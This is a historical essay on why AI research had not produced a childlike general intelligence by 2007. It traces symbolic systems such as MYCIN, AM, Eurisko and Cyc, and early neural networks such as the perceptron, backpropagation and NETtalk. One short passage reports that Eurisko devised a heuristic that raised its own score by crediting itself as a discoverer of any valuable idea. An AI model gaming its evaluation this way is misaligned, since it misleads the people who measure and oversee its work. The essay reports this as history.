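# Why AI research had not produced even a slow childlike intelligence by 2007

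## The question, the two research traditions and what machines could do in 2007

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines, mostly computer programs, that can do what takes intelligence in people. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s, and for the first half century they relied mainly on two methods. Some wrote facts and rules for a computer to reason with. Others trained networks of simple connected units on examples. By 2007 this work had led to cars that drove themselves through staged traffic and programs that beat world champions at board games, but not to a program with the general abilities of a small child.

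Those abilities are seeing and handling things, following what people say, learning new words and facts from experience, and knowing the countless things about the world that nobody bothers to tell a child. A program with all of them would count as a childlike intelligence even if it thought many times more slowly than a child. A good average across these abilities would not be enough. In 2013 researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave ConceptNet 4, a common-sense system from MIT, the verbal parts of an IQ test for preschoolers. Its average matched a four-year-old's, according to UIC Today's *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, but its scores varied far more across the parts than most children's do, and it did badly on "why" questions.

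### Why the question says "slow"

An obvious explanation for why no such program existed is that computers were too slow, and some researchers believed this early on. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalled that his work on computer vision in the early 1970s had convinced him that the laboratory's mainframe was far too weak for even simple stereo vision. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

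The word "slow" matters in this dispute because any computer with enough memory can simulate any other, though a weaker one takes longer to run the same program. If somebody had written a program that thought like a three-year-old but ran a thousand times too slowly, a thought that takes the child one second would take the program about 17 minutes. At a million times too slow, it would take eleven and a half days. Its builders could still ask it a question, wait for the answer, and recognise that it thought like a child.

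If researchers had lacked only speed, a correct program should already have existed by 2007 and merely run slowly. No such program existed, so they seem to have lacked something else, perhaps a body of knowledge or an idea nobody had yet had. Kassan made a similar argument in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine, in reply to those who expected faster chips to rescue the field. He wrote that unlimited power and storage would be of no use to researchers "because there aren't any programs" to run on them.

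McCarthy had made a more careful version of the point thirty years earlier, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might manage it if programmed well enough. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. A fast machine can be unnecessary for running a program and still be very useful for finding it. Moravec saw increasingly powerful computers as a platform for evolving the algorithms. The lack of even a slow program therefore shows that something other than speed was missing only if people could have found the program without fast machines to experiment on. Later sections test that condition against hardware estimates and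 experiments since 2007.

### Two ways to build a mind

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a plan for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They wrote that computers might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

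Both of the later traditions appear in their list of topics. One item is the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and another is how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.

The first idea grew into symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating explicit facts and rules that people have written. A very small symbolic program might hold one rule and one fact:

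- Rule: if *x* is a bird, then *x* can fly.
- Fact: Tweety is a bird.

The program matches the fact against the first half of the rule, replaces *x* with "Tweety", and stores a new fact: Tweety can fly. It does this without a picture of a bird, and would work just as well if the programmer had typed "blib" instead of "bird" throughout. If somebody then adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the program still concludes that Tweety can fly, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Symbolic researchers therefore developed forms of logic in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it when it meets an exception.

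In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the tradition's boldest claim, that a physical system for manipulating symbols has, as Kassan quotes them, "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The tradition's best-known products were expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow domain. MYCIN, an expert system from the mid-1970s, suggested diagnoses and treatments for bacterial infections of the blood.

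Connectionism grew out of the second idea. A connectionist trains a network of simple units by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Each unit multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With three inputs, the unit's output is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ ≥ θ

and 0 otherwise. Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and θ is the threshold. Take a unit meant to detect cups, whose inputs are 1 or 0 depending on whether a thing is hollow, has a handle and has fur. Let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, and the threshold 0.5. A hollow thing with a handle and no fur scores 0.9, and the unit switches on. Add fur and the score drops to 0.1, so the unit stays off. A cup without a handle still passes, at 0.6.

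A flowerpot also passes. A training procedure would respond to that mistake by lowering the weight on "hollow", perhaps to 0.4, and the flowerpot would then fail. But the cup without a handle would fail too, since it has the same three inputs. No choice of weights can separate the two, so the network needs more inputs, from which further units can build more useful features. Nobody writes a rule about cups at any stage, and whatever the network has learned about them is stored in the weights.

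The two traditions disagreed about the level at which to model the mind. Larry Yaeger of Indiana University described both positions in *AI* (Swaine, 2007), a survey of the field for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Symbolists want to explain human symbolic reasoning, so they model the mind at that level. Connectionists such as Yaeger believe that key aspects of what brains do cannot be modelled at that level, so they work closer to the neurons. The dispute continued in 2007, although Swaine judged that the balance had shifted towards connectionism and applied work.

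### What machines could do

Games were the field's clearest success. In July 2007 a team under Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer's playing program had surpassed human players more than a decade earlier. The proof also shows that researchers will tolerate a very slow computation when they trust the program.

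The world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a six-game match to the program Deep Fritz by four points to two, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). The value of chess programs as models of intelligence was less clear. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a layman's guide revised that November, complained that they substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. He pointed to Go, where players have to break a position into parts, analyse each part and work out how the parts interact. Go programs were still very bad, despite considerable effort.

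Driverless cars had improved quickly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its first race for them in 2004 on a 150-mile desert course, and the best car got about seven miles. Five cars finished the second race a year later. The third, in November 2007, took place in a mock city with 60 miles of roads and parking lots, where the cars had to obey traffic laws and avoid one another and professional stunt drivers (MIT Technology Review, *Champion Robot Car Declared*, 2007). Six vehicles finished, by DARPA's count. Most people would have guessed that driving in traffic is harder than anything a toddler does.

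Progress in language and vision was patchier. Speech recognition worked for limited purposes, such as taking flight numbers and city names over the telephone for United Airlines. McCarthy wrote that computers could understand text only in very limited domains, because they also needed to understand what the text was about.

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes an annual computer vision contest in which programs had to judge whether an ordinary photograph contained objects such as a chair or a dog, and draw a box around each one. The 2007 contest used 20 kinds of object, up from four in 2005. The organisers chose that number, so it doesn't measure the most that programs could handle. Caltech 256, another image collection of the time, had 256 categories, but most of its pictures showed a single object. The contest does show what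 researchers then considered a demanding test, and a two-year-old can already pick out well over 20 kinds of object in a cluttered kitchen.

### What a small child could do and machines could not

McCarthy wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. They might therefore have some abilities that children develop as teenagers, yet still lack "some abilities possessed by two year olds". Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, told Swaine much the same for the October 2007 article. He was enthusiastic about the new supply of data on the web but saw great challenges in making systems as flexible, or "as intellectually resilient", as a two-year-old.

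These are two experts' judgements, and nobody had sat a program and a toddler down to the same battery of tests. They carry weight all the same, because McCarthy had spent his career on logic and Brooks had spent his on robots, and the two had no common theory to defend. One working program would also have been enough to prove them wrong. Other sources from around that time make the gap more concrete. A child somewhere between two and five can:

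- Recognise a cup as a cup when its shape or size changes. Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, gave this as an example of what a toddler does easily. Brooks told her in 2005 that no robot really understood the objects it met outside the laboratory.
- Pick things up and do something with them. Robots had become fairly good at finding their way around, Brooks said in the same interview, but none of them manipulated its environment.
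- Treat a room as full of solid things that last and can move. In *The Well-Designed Child* (2007), a set of slides, McCarthy argued that evolution gives babies some of this knowledge from the start. Computers, he wrote in his guide, had only limited ways to represent three-dimensional information directly, and these were worse than whatever humans use.
- Follow a simple children's story. Nobody in the 1970s could get a computer close to a four-year-old's comprehension of one, according to American Heritage, and McCarthy's verdict on language in 2007 suggests that this had not changed.
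- Know that you can pull something with a string but cannot push it. Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, used this example in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview from November 2010. He had heard of no machine that could answer a question that depended on it. If none could in 2010, it is very unlikely that one could in 2007.
- Learn most of this without formal lessons. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed building a simple learner, a "child machine", and educating it. McCarthy expected the idea to work eventually, but programs could not yet learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, or learn much by reading.

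A single child does all of these things and uses each to help with the others. When she hears a story about a kite, she can draw on what she knows about string. The successes of 2007 were separate programs, and the checkers proof did not help with parking a car.

### The competing explanations

Six explanations recur in the literature. The first is a lack of computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that his machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems. Other researchers thought that programs knew too little and that people would have to enter an enormous amount of knowledge. According to McCarthy, most AI researchers in 2007 believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas.

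Brooks had built a humanoid robot, Cog, on the theory that human cognition develops through the body's interaction with its surroundings. "Physical grounding is critical," he said in MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* Minsky blamed incentives, including the loss of laboratories and companies willing to start projects that would take ten years to produce results. The sixth explanation is too little data. Brooks's remark about the web hints at this, because if a large supply of text and pictures to mine brought AI to a new threshold, the lack of one may have held earlier programs back.

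The explanations can be true together. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec himself said he thought human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. Looking for a way to tell these two needs apart, Hanson (1998) had reasoned in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that a field's programs should improve as computers get faster if processor speed is the limit, but that there is no particular reason to expect this if knowledge is. The same approach extends to the other explanations, although some of their predictions overlap.

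| Explanation | What one would expect to observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Programs improve in step with hardware, and known methods begin to show childlike abilities on much faster machines or over much longer runs. |
| Missing knowledge | Programs fail for want of everyday facts and become steadily more general as people enter more of them. |
| Missing ideas | Extra power, facts and examples bring little until somebody invents a better method, which then works even on old hardware. |
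| No body | Programs without senses and limbs stall on everyday matters, while robots that learn by acting get further. |
| Wrong incentives | Money and people move from general intelligence to narrow products, and patient, well-funded general projects do better than the rest. |
| Too little data | Existing learning methods do far better on many more examples, with no new principle. |

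## How symbolic programs failed: narrow competence and the cost of entering knowledge

If programs mainly lacked knowledge, they should have become steadily more general as people entered more of it. Symbolic AI is a good test of this because people can count the facts and rules in its programs. Between the 1950s and 2007, its researchers went from writing programs with almost no knowledge of the world to building one with more than a million hand-written facts.

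### Puzzles and toy blocks

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw started work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. They wanted a single method that would work on any problem once somebody had described it. Their method compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and uses a table to find an action that reduces that kind of difference. If something blocks the action, the program treats removing the obstacle as a smaller problem and works on it in the same way. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop.

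By the late 1960s the program could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. But for each kind, a person first had to write down the objects, the permitted actions, the differences that mattered and a table linking differences to actions. This was quick for a puzzle with a few discs and three pegs, but for the school run the description would have to cover cars, batteries, shops, telephones and anything else that could go wrong. The program also carried nothing over from one puzzle to the next, and on harder problems the number of action sequences it might have to try grew exponentially.

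Terry Winograd took the opposite approach at MIT between 1968 and 1970. He gave his program, SHRDLU, complete knowledge of a very small world: a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids, a box, and an arm to move them. The program carried out instructions and answered questions that a user typed in English, and it could report why it had made an earlier move. A user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a certain kind of stack, and then ask the program to build one.

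Part of SHRDLU's skill with language came from checking its model of the table. The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on the block and has to go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid has to go on top of it. SHRDLU searched its model for a blue pyramid on a block, and if it found one, it took the first reading.

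This worked because the model contained everything that was true on the table. Nobody has an equally complete model of a kitchen. Winograd had also tied the words to small procedures that ran on the model, so a new subject required new procedures and a new model. Nobody extended the program to ordinary conversation, and Winograd later gave up this line of research.

### MYCIN

MYCIN's world was small too, but it was one in which good advice could save lives. Its builders at Stanford entered about 450 rules and another 1,000 facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's book on the project. In English, one of the rules runs roughly like this:

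- If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain stain),
- and it has the shape of a rod,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

To identify an organism, the program works backwards from the rules that conclude with an identity. It checks their conditions one by one and asks the doctor when it cannot work out an answer from other rules. Lecture slides from MIT show part of a consultation in which the doctor types that the organism's identity is unknown, that it is a rod and that it is gram-negative. If the doctor then adds that it grows without oxygen, all three conditions for *Bacteroides* hold, and the program records that identity with a certainty of 0.6.

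That number is a certainty factor, which can run from −1 to +1, as *Details of the Consultation System* explains. If the doctor is only 0.7 sure about the oxygen, the conclusion gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. When a second rule with certainty *b* supports a conclusion that already has certainty *a*, the total becomes

a + b(1 − a).

Two weak rules of 0.1 each therefore give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 an organism needed to be considered for treatment. The builders needed a threshold because a very sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease.

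These simple methods were enough to perform at an expert level. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the patients' own doctors. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the hundred prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 62.5% for the best faculty member and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, which the student did three times.

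Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that the program was about as good as the specialists on this one task. That is still impressive for a program with a few hundred rules.

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) described how MYCIN failed just outside that task. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera damages the intestines and the body loses fluid through diarrhoea. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

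The error follows from what MYCIN could represent. Its variables stood for things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics. It could not refer to doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It took the patient's name, age and sex as input, but no variable stood for a patient, so it could not compare one patient with another or easily learn from its cases. MYCIN also did not represent the passage of time. It based its recommendation on the findings at a single moment and did not predict what the treatment would do.

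To catch the mistake, a program would have to track two processes at once, the drug killing the bacteria and the loss of fluid killing the patient, and compute which would finish first. McCarthy called a convenient way of expressing knowledge about simultaneous events "a major unsolved problem of AI". Adding a rule about fluids for cholera would have fixed only that case, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

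McCarthy called programs like this "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. He showed this with another trick, which the MYCIN team reported in their book. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which the builders had added to stop it asking silly questions. McCarthy told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and it accepted this.

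MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, only partly because it was brittle. A consultation also took 50 or 60 typed answers, and doctors preferred to telephone a specialist. The program ran only on computers that hospitals did not have. The cholera case is therefore much better evidence about MYCIN's intelligence than its lack of use in hospitals, which is weak evidence.

### Getting the rules out of the experts

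*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the MYCIN team found simple backward reasoning good enough, but that knowledge acquisition was "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Specialists found it easier to criticise rules when applied to a particular case than in the abstract. First versions of rules were often too general, so the team had to run cases, find the faulty rule with the specialist's help, correct it and start again. Some of the government agencies that the team asked for money seemed to underestimate this work and to think that copying textbook sentences into rules would give a program a doctor's expertise.

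The team tried several ways to make entering knowledge easier. Letting doctors enter rules without a programmer's help mostly failed, since the more complex the field, the less time its experts seemed to have. The team considered having a program read journal articles, but someone would first have had to rewrite the articles in simple language, which took as much thought as writing the rules. The team had no tool for reconciling two experts who used different concepts, and its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

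The team then found a second problem with the rules when they built a tutor on top of MYCIN. They had assumed that whatever was enough to solve a case would be enough to teach a student, but the tutor did not work well because the rules left out the reasons behind them. A rule that leads from A to B may summarize a chain A → A₁ → A₂ → B, and MYCIN stored only A and B.

The rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug binds to growing teeth and stains them. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth to save a child's life, but a program that has only the rule has no basis for making that decision. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a 1981 Stanford report, argued that such rules rest on unstated models of disease, and that making this knowledge explicit would make a system easier to understand and modify.

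### AM and Eurisko

Because getting knowledge out of people was so slow, Doug Lenat tried to build a program that could find things out for itself in his doctoral work at Stanford. The program, AM, was finished in 1976. It started with 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. One was that if a concept has very few examples, it may be worth looking for a more general version of it. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and always did the one with the highest score.

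It found numbers in a surprising way. Suppose a program defines equality of two lists like this:

- Two empty lists are equal.
- Two non-empty lists are equal if their first items are equal *and* the rest of each list is equal to the rest of the other.

With the clause about first items deleted, the definition still works, but it is true of any two lists of the same length, whatever they contain. Lists that share only their length can reasonably stand in for a number. From there AM went on to arithmetic, divisors and primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat checked in regularly and gave familiar names to the concepts he recognised.

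Then AM stopped making discoveries. By Lenat's reckoning, a typical discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and a typical heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. With *D* discoveries and *H* heuristics, 24*D* ≈ 24*H*, so AM could be expected to make about as many discoveries as it had heuristics. It could invent concepts but not good heuristics for exploring them, so a longer run would not have helped. In the end it returned to elementary arithmetic and stopped, with a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200.

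In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown gave a less flattering account of the early successes. Lenat had written AM in Lisp, a programming language whose functions closely resemble mathematical definitions, so a small change to a function, such as deleting a clause, often produces another sensible piece of mathematics. They also found that Lenat had unknowingly built a good deal of mathematical judgement into apparently trivial parts of the program, such as the tests for whether two concepts were similar or whether something happened "not often".

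Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a machine can generate true theorems from a set of axioms without end, and that the difficulty is telling which ones mathematicians would find interesting. Lenat had already built much of that judgment into AM.

His next program, Eurisko, could also change its own heuristics, which Lenat had written in a language designed for the purpose. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament of a space-battle game in which players designed fleets within a budget. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. The program ran overnight for a total of about 1,300 hours, and in the mornings Lenat removed bad heuristics and added others. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%.

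Eurisko needed the human supervision. One of its new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible score, and Lenat could not at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable idea. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blamed AM's failure on its inability to find new heuristics, but Eurisko could find them and still ran out of new ideas. It needed heuristics for inventing heuristics, and these also stopped being productive.

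Most of this diagnosis comes from Lenat himself, who did not publish the code of either program. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM's apparent promise had come to nothing and that no automated super-mathematicians had followed. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. His criticism is fair, because although AM clearly stopped, it is less certain that a lack of heuristics was the whole reason.

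### Cyc

Lenat concluded that his programs stopped making new discoveries because they contained too little knowledge outside their own subjects. People who get stuck can draw on the rest of what they know, including analogies from distant subjects. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to give a program that kind of background knowledge.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that one large store of general knowledge would solve both brittleness and the knowledge bottleneck. A program whose specialised rules failed could fall back on more general ones, as a stumped doctor might think of the disease as an enemy and look for ways to contain it. Adding knowledge would also become easier, because the program could take in a new fact by copying a similar one and changing the details, much as people learn new things by relating them to what they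 already know. According to this argument, which is Lenat's knowledge hypothesis, a program is narrow because it knows too little, and once it knows enough it can acquire the rest for itself.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, used a few short sentences to show why the store of knowledge had to be so large. The pen must be an enclosure in "The box is in the pen", but it is probably something to write with in "The pen is in the box", because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. In another pair of sentences, the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. In a third example, Mary pours water into a kettle and later, when the kettle whistles, into a cup. A translator into Japanese needs to know that the water is now hot, because Japanese has no single word for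 liquid water.

Each ambiguous sentence needs a different fact to resolve it, and the next sentence could need any of millions. SHRDLU could settle an ambiguity by checking a table with a few blocks on it, but Cyc would need facts about the everyday world. Lenat thought that word statistics could not resolve such cases and that programs could not learn the necessary facts by reading, because they needed those facts to read. He planned to have people "prime the pump" by entering a million axioms by hand, and expected machine learning and language understanding to take over from the mid-1990s.

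The axioms state things too obvious for an encyclopedia. Lenat's examples include the facts that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and that cutting up peanut butter gives smaller lumps of peanut butter, whereas sawing a table in two does not give two tables. Even these have exceptions, since a surgeon can see a heart and nobody can see a nose in the dark. Lenat's team had to attach each axiom to one or more contexts, such as "there is enough light", and treat it as true only by default. They also gave up numerical certainties like MYCIN's, because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Their original language, which described each concept by filling in a form, was awkward for statements about beliefs or about one thing being between two others, so they replaced it with a richer logic.

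By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written axioms and 100,000 concepts, after what Lenat called a person-century of work. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would bring Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows. But even in the early 2020s, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, it had only about 30 million, according to Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project.

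Cyc had some uses. A prototype from the 1990s searched databases for entries that made no sense, such as employees hired before their birth or listed as their own emergency contacts. Other prototypes found captioned pictures by meaning and filled in tables from several databases at once. In 2016 Lenat declared the work largely done and turned to selling Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for medical studies. The company withdrew its free public version the following year, and Lenat died in 2023. Cyc had not begun to educate itself by reading, and Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence.

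### Too little knowledge, or the wrong kind?

"Too little knowledge" describes all of these programs. MYCIN lacked a specific fact about cholera, and Cyc's defenders can say that it never came near 100 million assertions. But the knowledge hypothesis also predicted that each new fact would take less work to add as the store grew, and one can check that with far fewer assertions.

Neither the pace of entering axioms nor the later fall in cost suggests that the system had begun to acquire knowledge by itself. A million axioms in 100 person-years is one every 12 minutes of work, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Thirty million in 2,000 person-years is one every 8 minutes, so the average time per axiom fell by only a third while the store grew thirtyfold. These figures are rough, and Lenat warned against taking the counts too seriously, since one general rule about professions can replace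 a million statements like "doctors are rarely plumbers". The cost of an assertion fell sharply after 2015, from about $5 to about 70 cents on Liu's estimates, but by then the company was working for particular customers, whose written business rules are much easier to formalise than common sense.

MYCIN's rules held knowledge in a form that limited how it could be used. McCarthy gave the example that objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this one fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one or work out why there wasn't one. A rule like MYCIN's states the fact only as a step in one procedure, so each new use needs a new rule.

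Cyc went a long way towards solving this. Its axioms were meant for any purpose, and a researcher quoted in Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* still considered it the most advanced knowledge base in the range of human thought it could express. A lack of expressive power therefore does not explain why Cyc did not succeed. But reasoning in such a rich language was difficult, and Lenat's team gave up any guarantee that the program would find every conclusion that followed from its axioms.

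Knowledge can also have the wrong form if a program cannot easily improve it. AM made progress where a small change to its code produced a sensible new idea, and it stalled on heuristics, where small changes usually produced nonsense. Answering a question after his 1983 lecture, McCarthy said more generally that for a program to learn, a small change in its behaviour has to correspond to a small change in how it stores that behaviour. He called the methods of the time "education by brain surgery". Cyc had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Somebody had to choose the right concepts and context for each new axiom, and the program never became good enough at this to take over.

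The main failure was in how the programs acquired knowledge, which people could not automate largely because of the form the knowledge took. Later developments support this reading, since programs trained on huge amounts of text now handle sentences like Lenat's without hand-written axioms. He seems to have been right that understanding takes a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong that statistics could not supply it.

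Computer speed did not limit MYCIN or AM. MYCIN took only a few seconds to reason, and a faster computer would have recommended the same treatment sooner. AM stopped because it had nothing left worth doing. But learning from billions of words takes far more computing power than Lenat could have bought in 1984, so weak hardware may be part of the reason knowledge had to be entered by hand, which was slow and costly.

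## What neural networks achieved and failed to achieve from 1958 to 2007

Neural networks avoid the knowledge bottleneck because nobody has to enter their knowledge by hand. Connectionists did better than the builders of MYCIN and Cyc at some kinds of perception, such as reading handwriting, but they came no closer to a childlike intelligence. This suggests that the need to enter knowledge by hand was not the only thing holding AI back.

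### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, proposed in *The Perceptron* (1958) that a brain starts with largely random wiring and stores what it learns as changes to its connections, without keeping a coded copy of what it has seen. He first demonstrated the idea by simulating a network on an IBM 704 mainframe. The network's task was very simple, since each input was a white card with one black dot, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*.

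His laboratory then built a machine, the Mark I. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight response units. Wires connected the sensors to the association units effectively at random, and training did not change them. The machine's only memory was the positions of 512 electrical dials between the association units and the response units, each turned by a small motor at no more than a sixteenth of a revolution a minute. To train the machine, an operator showed it a shape, looked at the response lamps and flipped a switch beside each wrong one. The motors then weakened the connections that had produced the mistake.

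Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported that after training on the letter X, this machine responded to every X but also to 59% of the other letters, including every E and every O. With four views of each simple shape from different positions, an X detector's false alarms fell from 27% to 3%. The machine also found the silhouette of a ship against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 trials. Murray's team had to trace and fill in these silhouettes because the grid registered only black and white, which reduced a real aerial photograph to a jumble of spots.

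Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model", so its poor performance at interpreting photographs would not have troubled him much. The more serious weakness was that only the last set of connections could learn. If the random association units did not detect useful features, the machine could not develop better ones. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on what such a network could compute. More layers of trainable units would remove those limits, but nobody had a good way to train them.

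### How backpropagation works

When a network with a middle layer gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which units caused the error. The trainer knows what the output should have been but not what the middle, or "hidden", units should have done. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made a solution widely known. Others had found versions of it independently, and Paul Werbos had described one in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

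Their units do not switch abruptly on or off at a threshold. A unit whose weighted inputs add up to *x* has the output

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight therefore makes a small change in the output, which is what McCarthy had said a learning program would need.

An example network has one input fixed at 1, two hidden units (A and B), and one output unit. The weights from the input to A and B are both 0. The weight from A to the output is 2, and the weight from B to the output is −2. The output should be 1.

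1. **Run the network forwards.** A and B each receive a total of 0, so each has an output of 0.5. The output unit receives 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and its output is also 0.5.
2. **Measure the error at the output.** The output is off by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Multiply this by the steepness of the unit's curve, y(1 − y) = 0.25, to get an error signal of −0.125.
3. **Pass the signal backwards.** Multiply it by the weight of each connection and by the steepness of each hidden unit's curve. A gets −0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.0625, and B gets +0.0625.
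4. **Change the weights.** For each connection, multiply the error signal of the unit it leads to by the output of the unit it comes from, and subtract the result from the weight. The weights into the output unit become 2.0625 and −1.9375. Those into A and B become 0.0625 and −0.0625.

When the network runs again, its output is 0.53. The procedure has made A more active, because A pushes the output up, and B less active, because B pushes it down, although nobody specified what either unit should do. In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the signals sent back by all the units it feeds, and the trainer repeats the cycle over many examples. The starting weights are small random numbers, because two hidden units with identical weights would keep receiving identical corrections.

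Rumelhart and colleagues trained one network to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. It found a neat solution with only two hidden units. The weights on one side of the row were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the other side mirrored them with the signs reversed, so the weighted inputs cancelled to zero only when the pattern was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns, which left no new patterns to test the network on.

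A second network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", it had to output the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right, though four is a very small test. Its hidden units had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which appeared in the input. The perceptron could not have formed such features.

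### Reading aloud, driving and reading digits

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) applied the method to a harder problem. Its network, NETtalk, took in seven letters at a time and picked a speech sound for the middle one, which a commercial synthesiser then played. Early in training it babbled, because it could tell vowels from consonants but used the same vowel every time. With 120 hidden units, it got 98% of sounds right on the 1,000 most common English words. It then got 77% of sounds right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through that dictionary. If mistakes were random, a network with 90% accuracy would get a whole six-letter word right only about half the time.

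Without any hidden units, the network still scored 82% on the common words, so much of the task was easy. Accuracy improved with more hidden units, a second hidden layer and a wider input window, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources had limited them to small networks. Their computer trained a network of 10,000 weights at about two letters a second, so one pass through the dictionary would take around 19 hours, assuming seven letters a word. We would expect these results if limited computing power was holding networks back, at least on this task.

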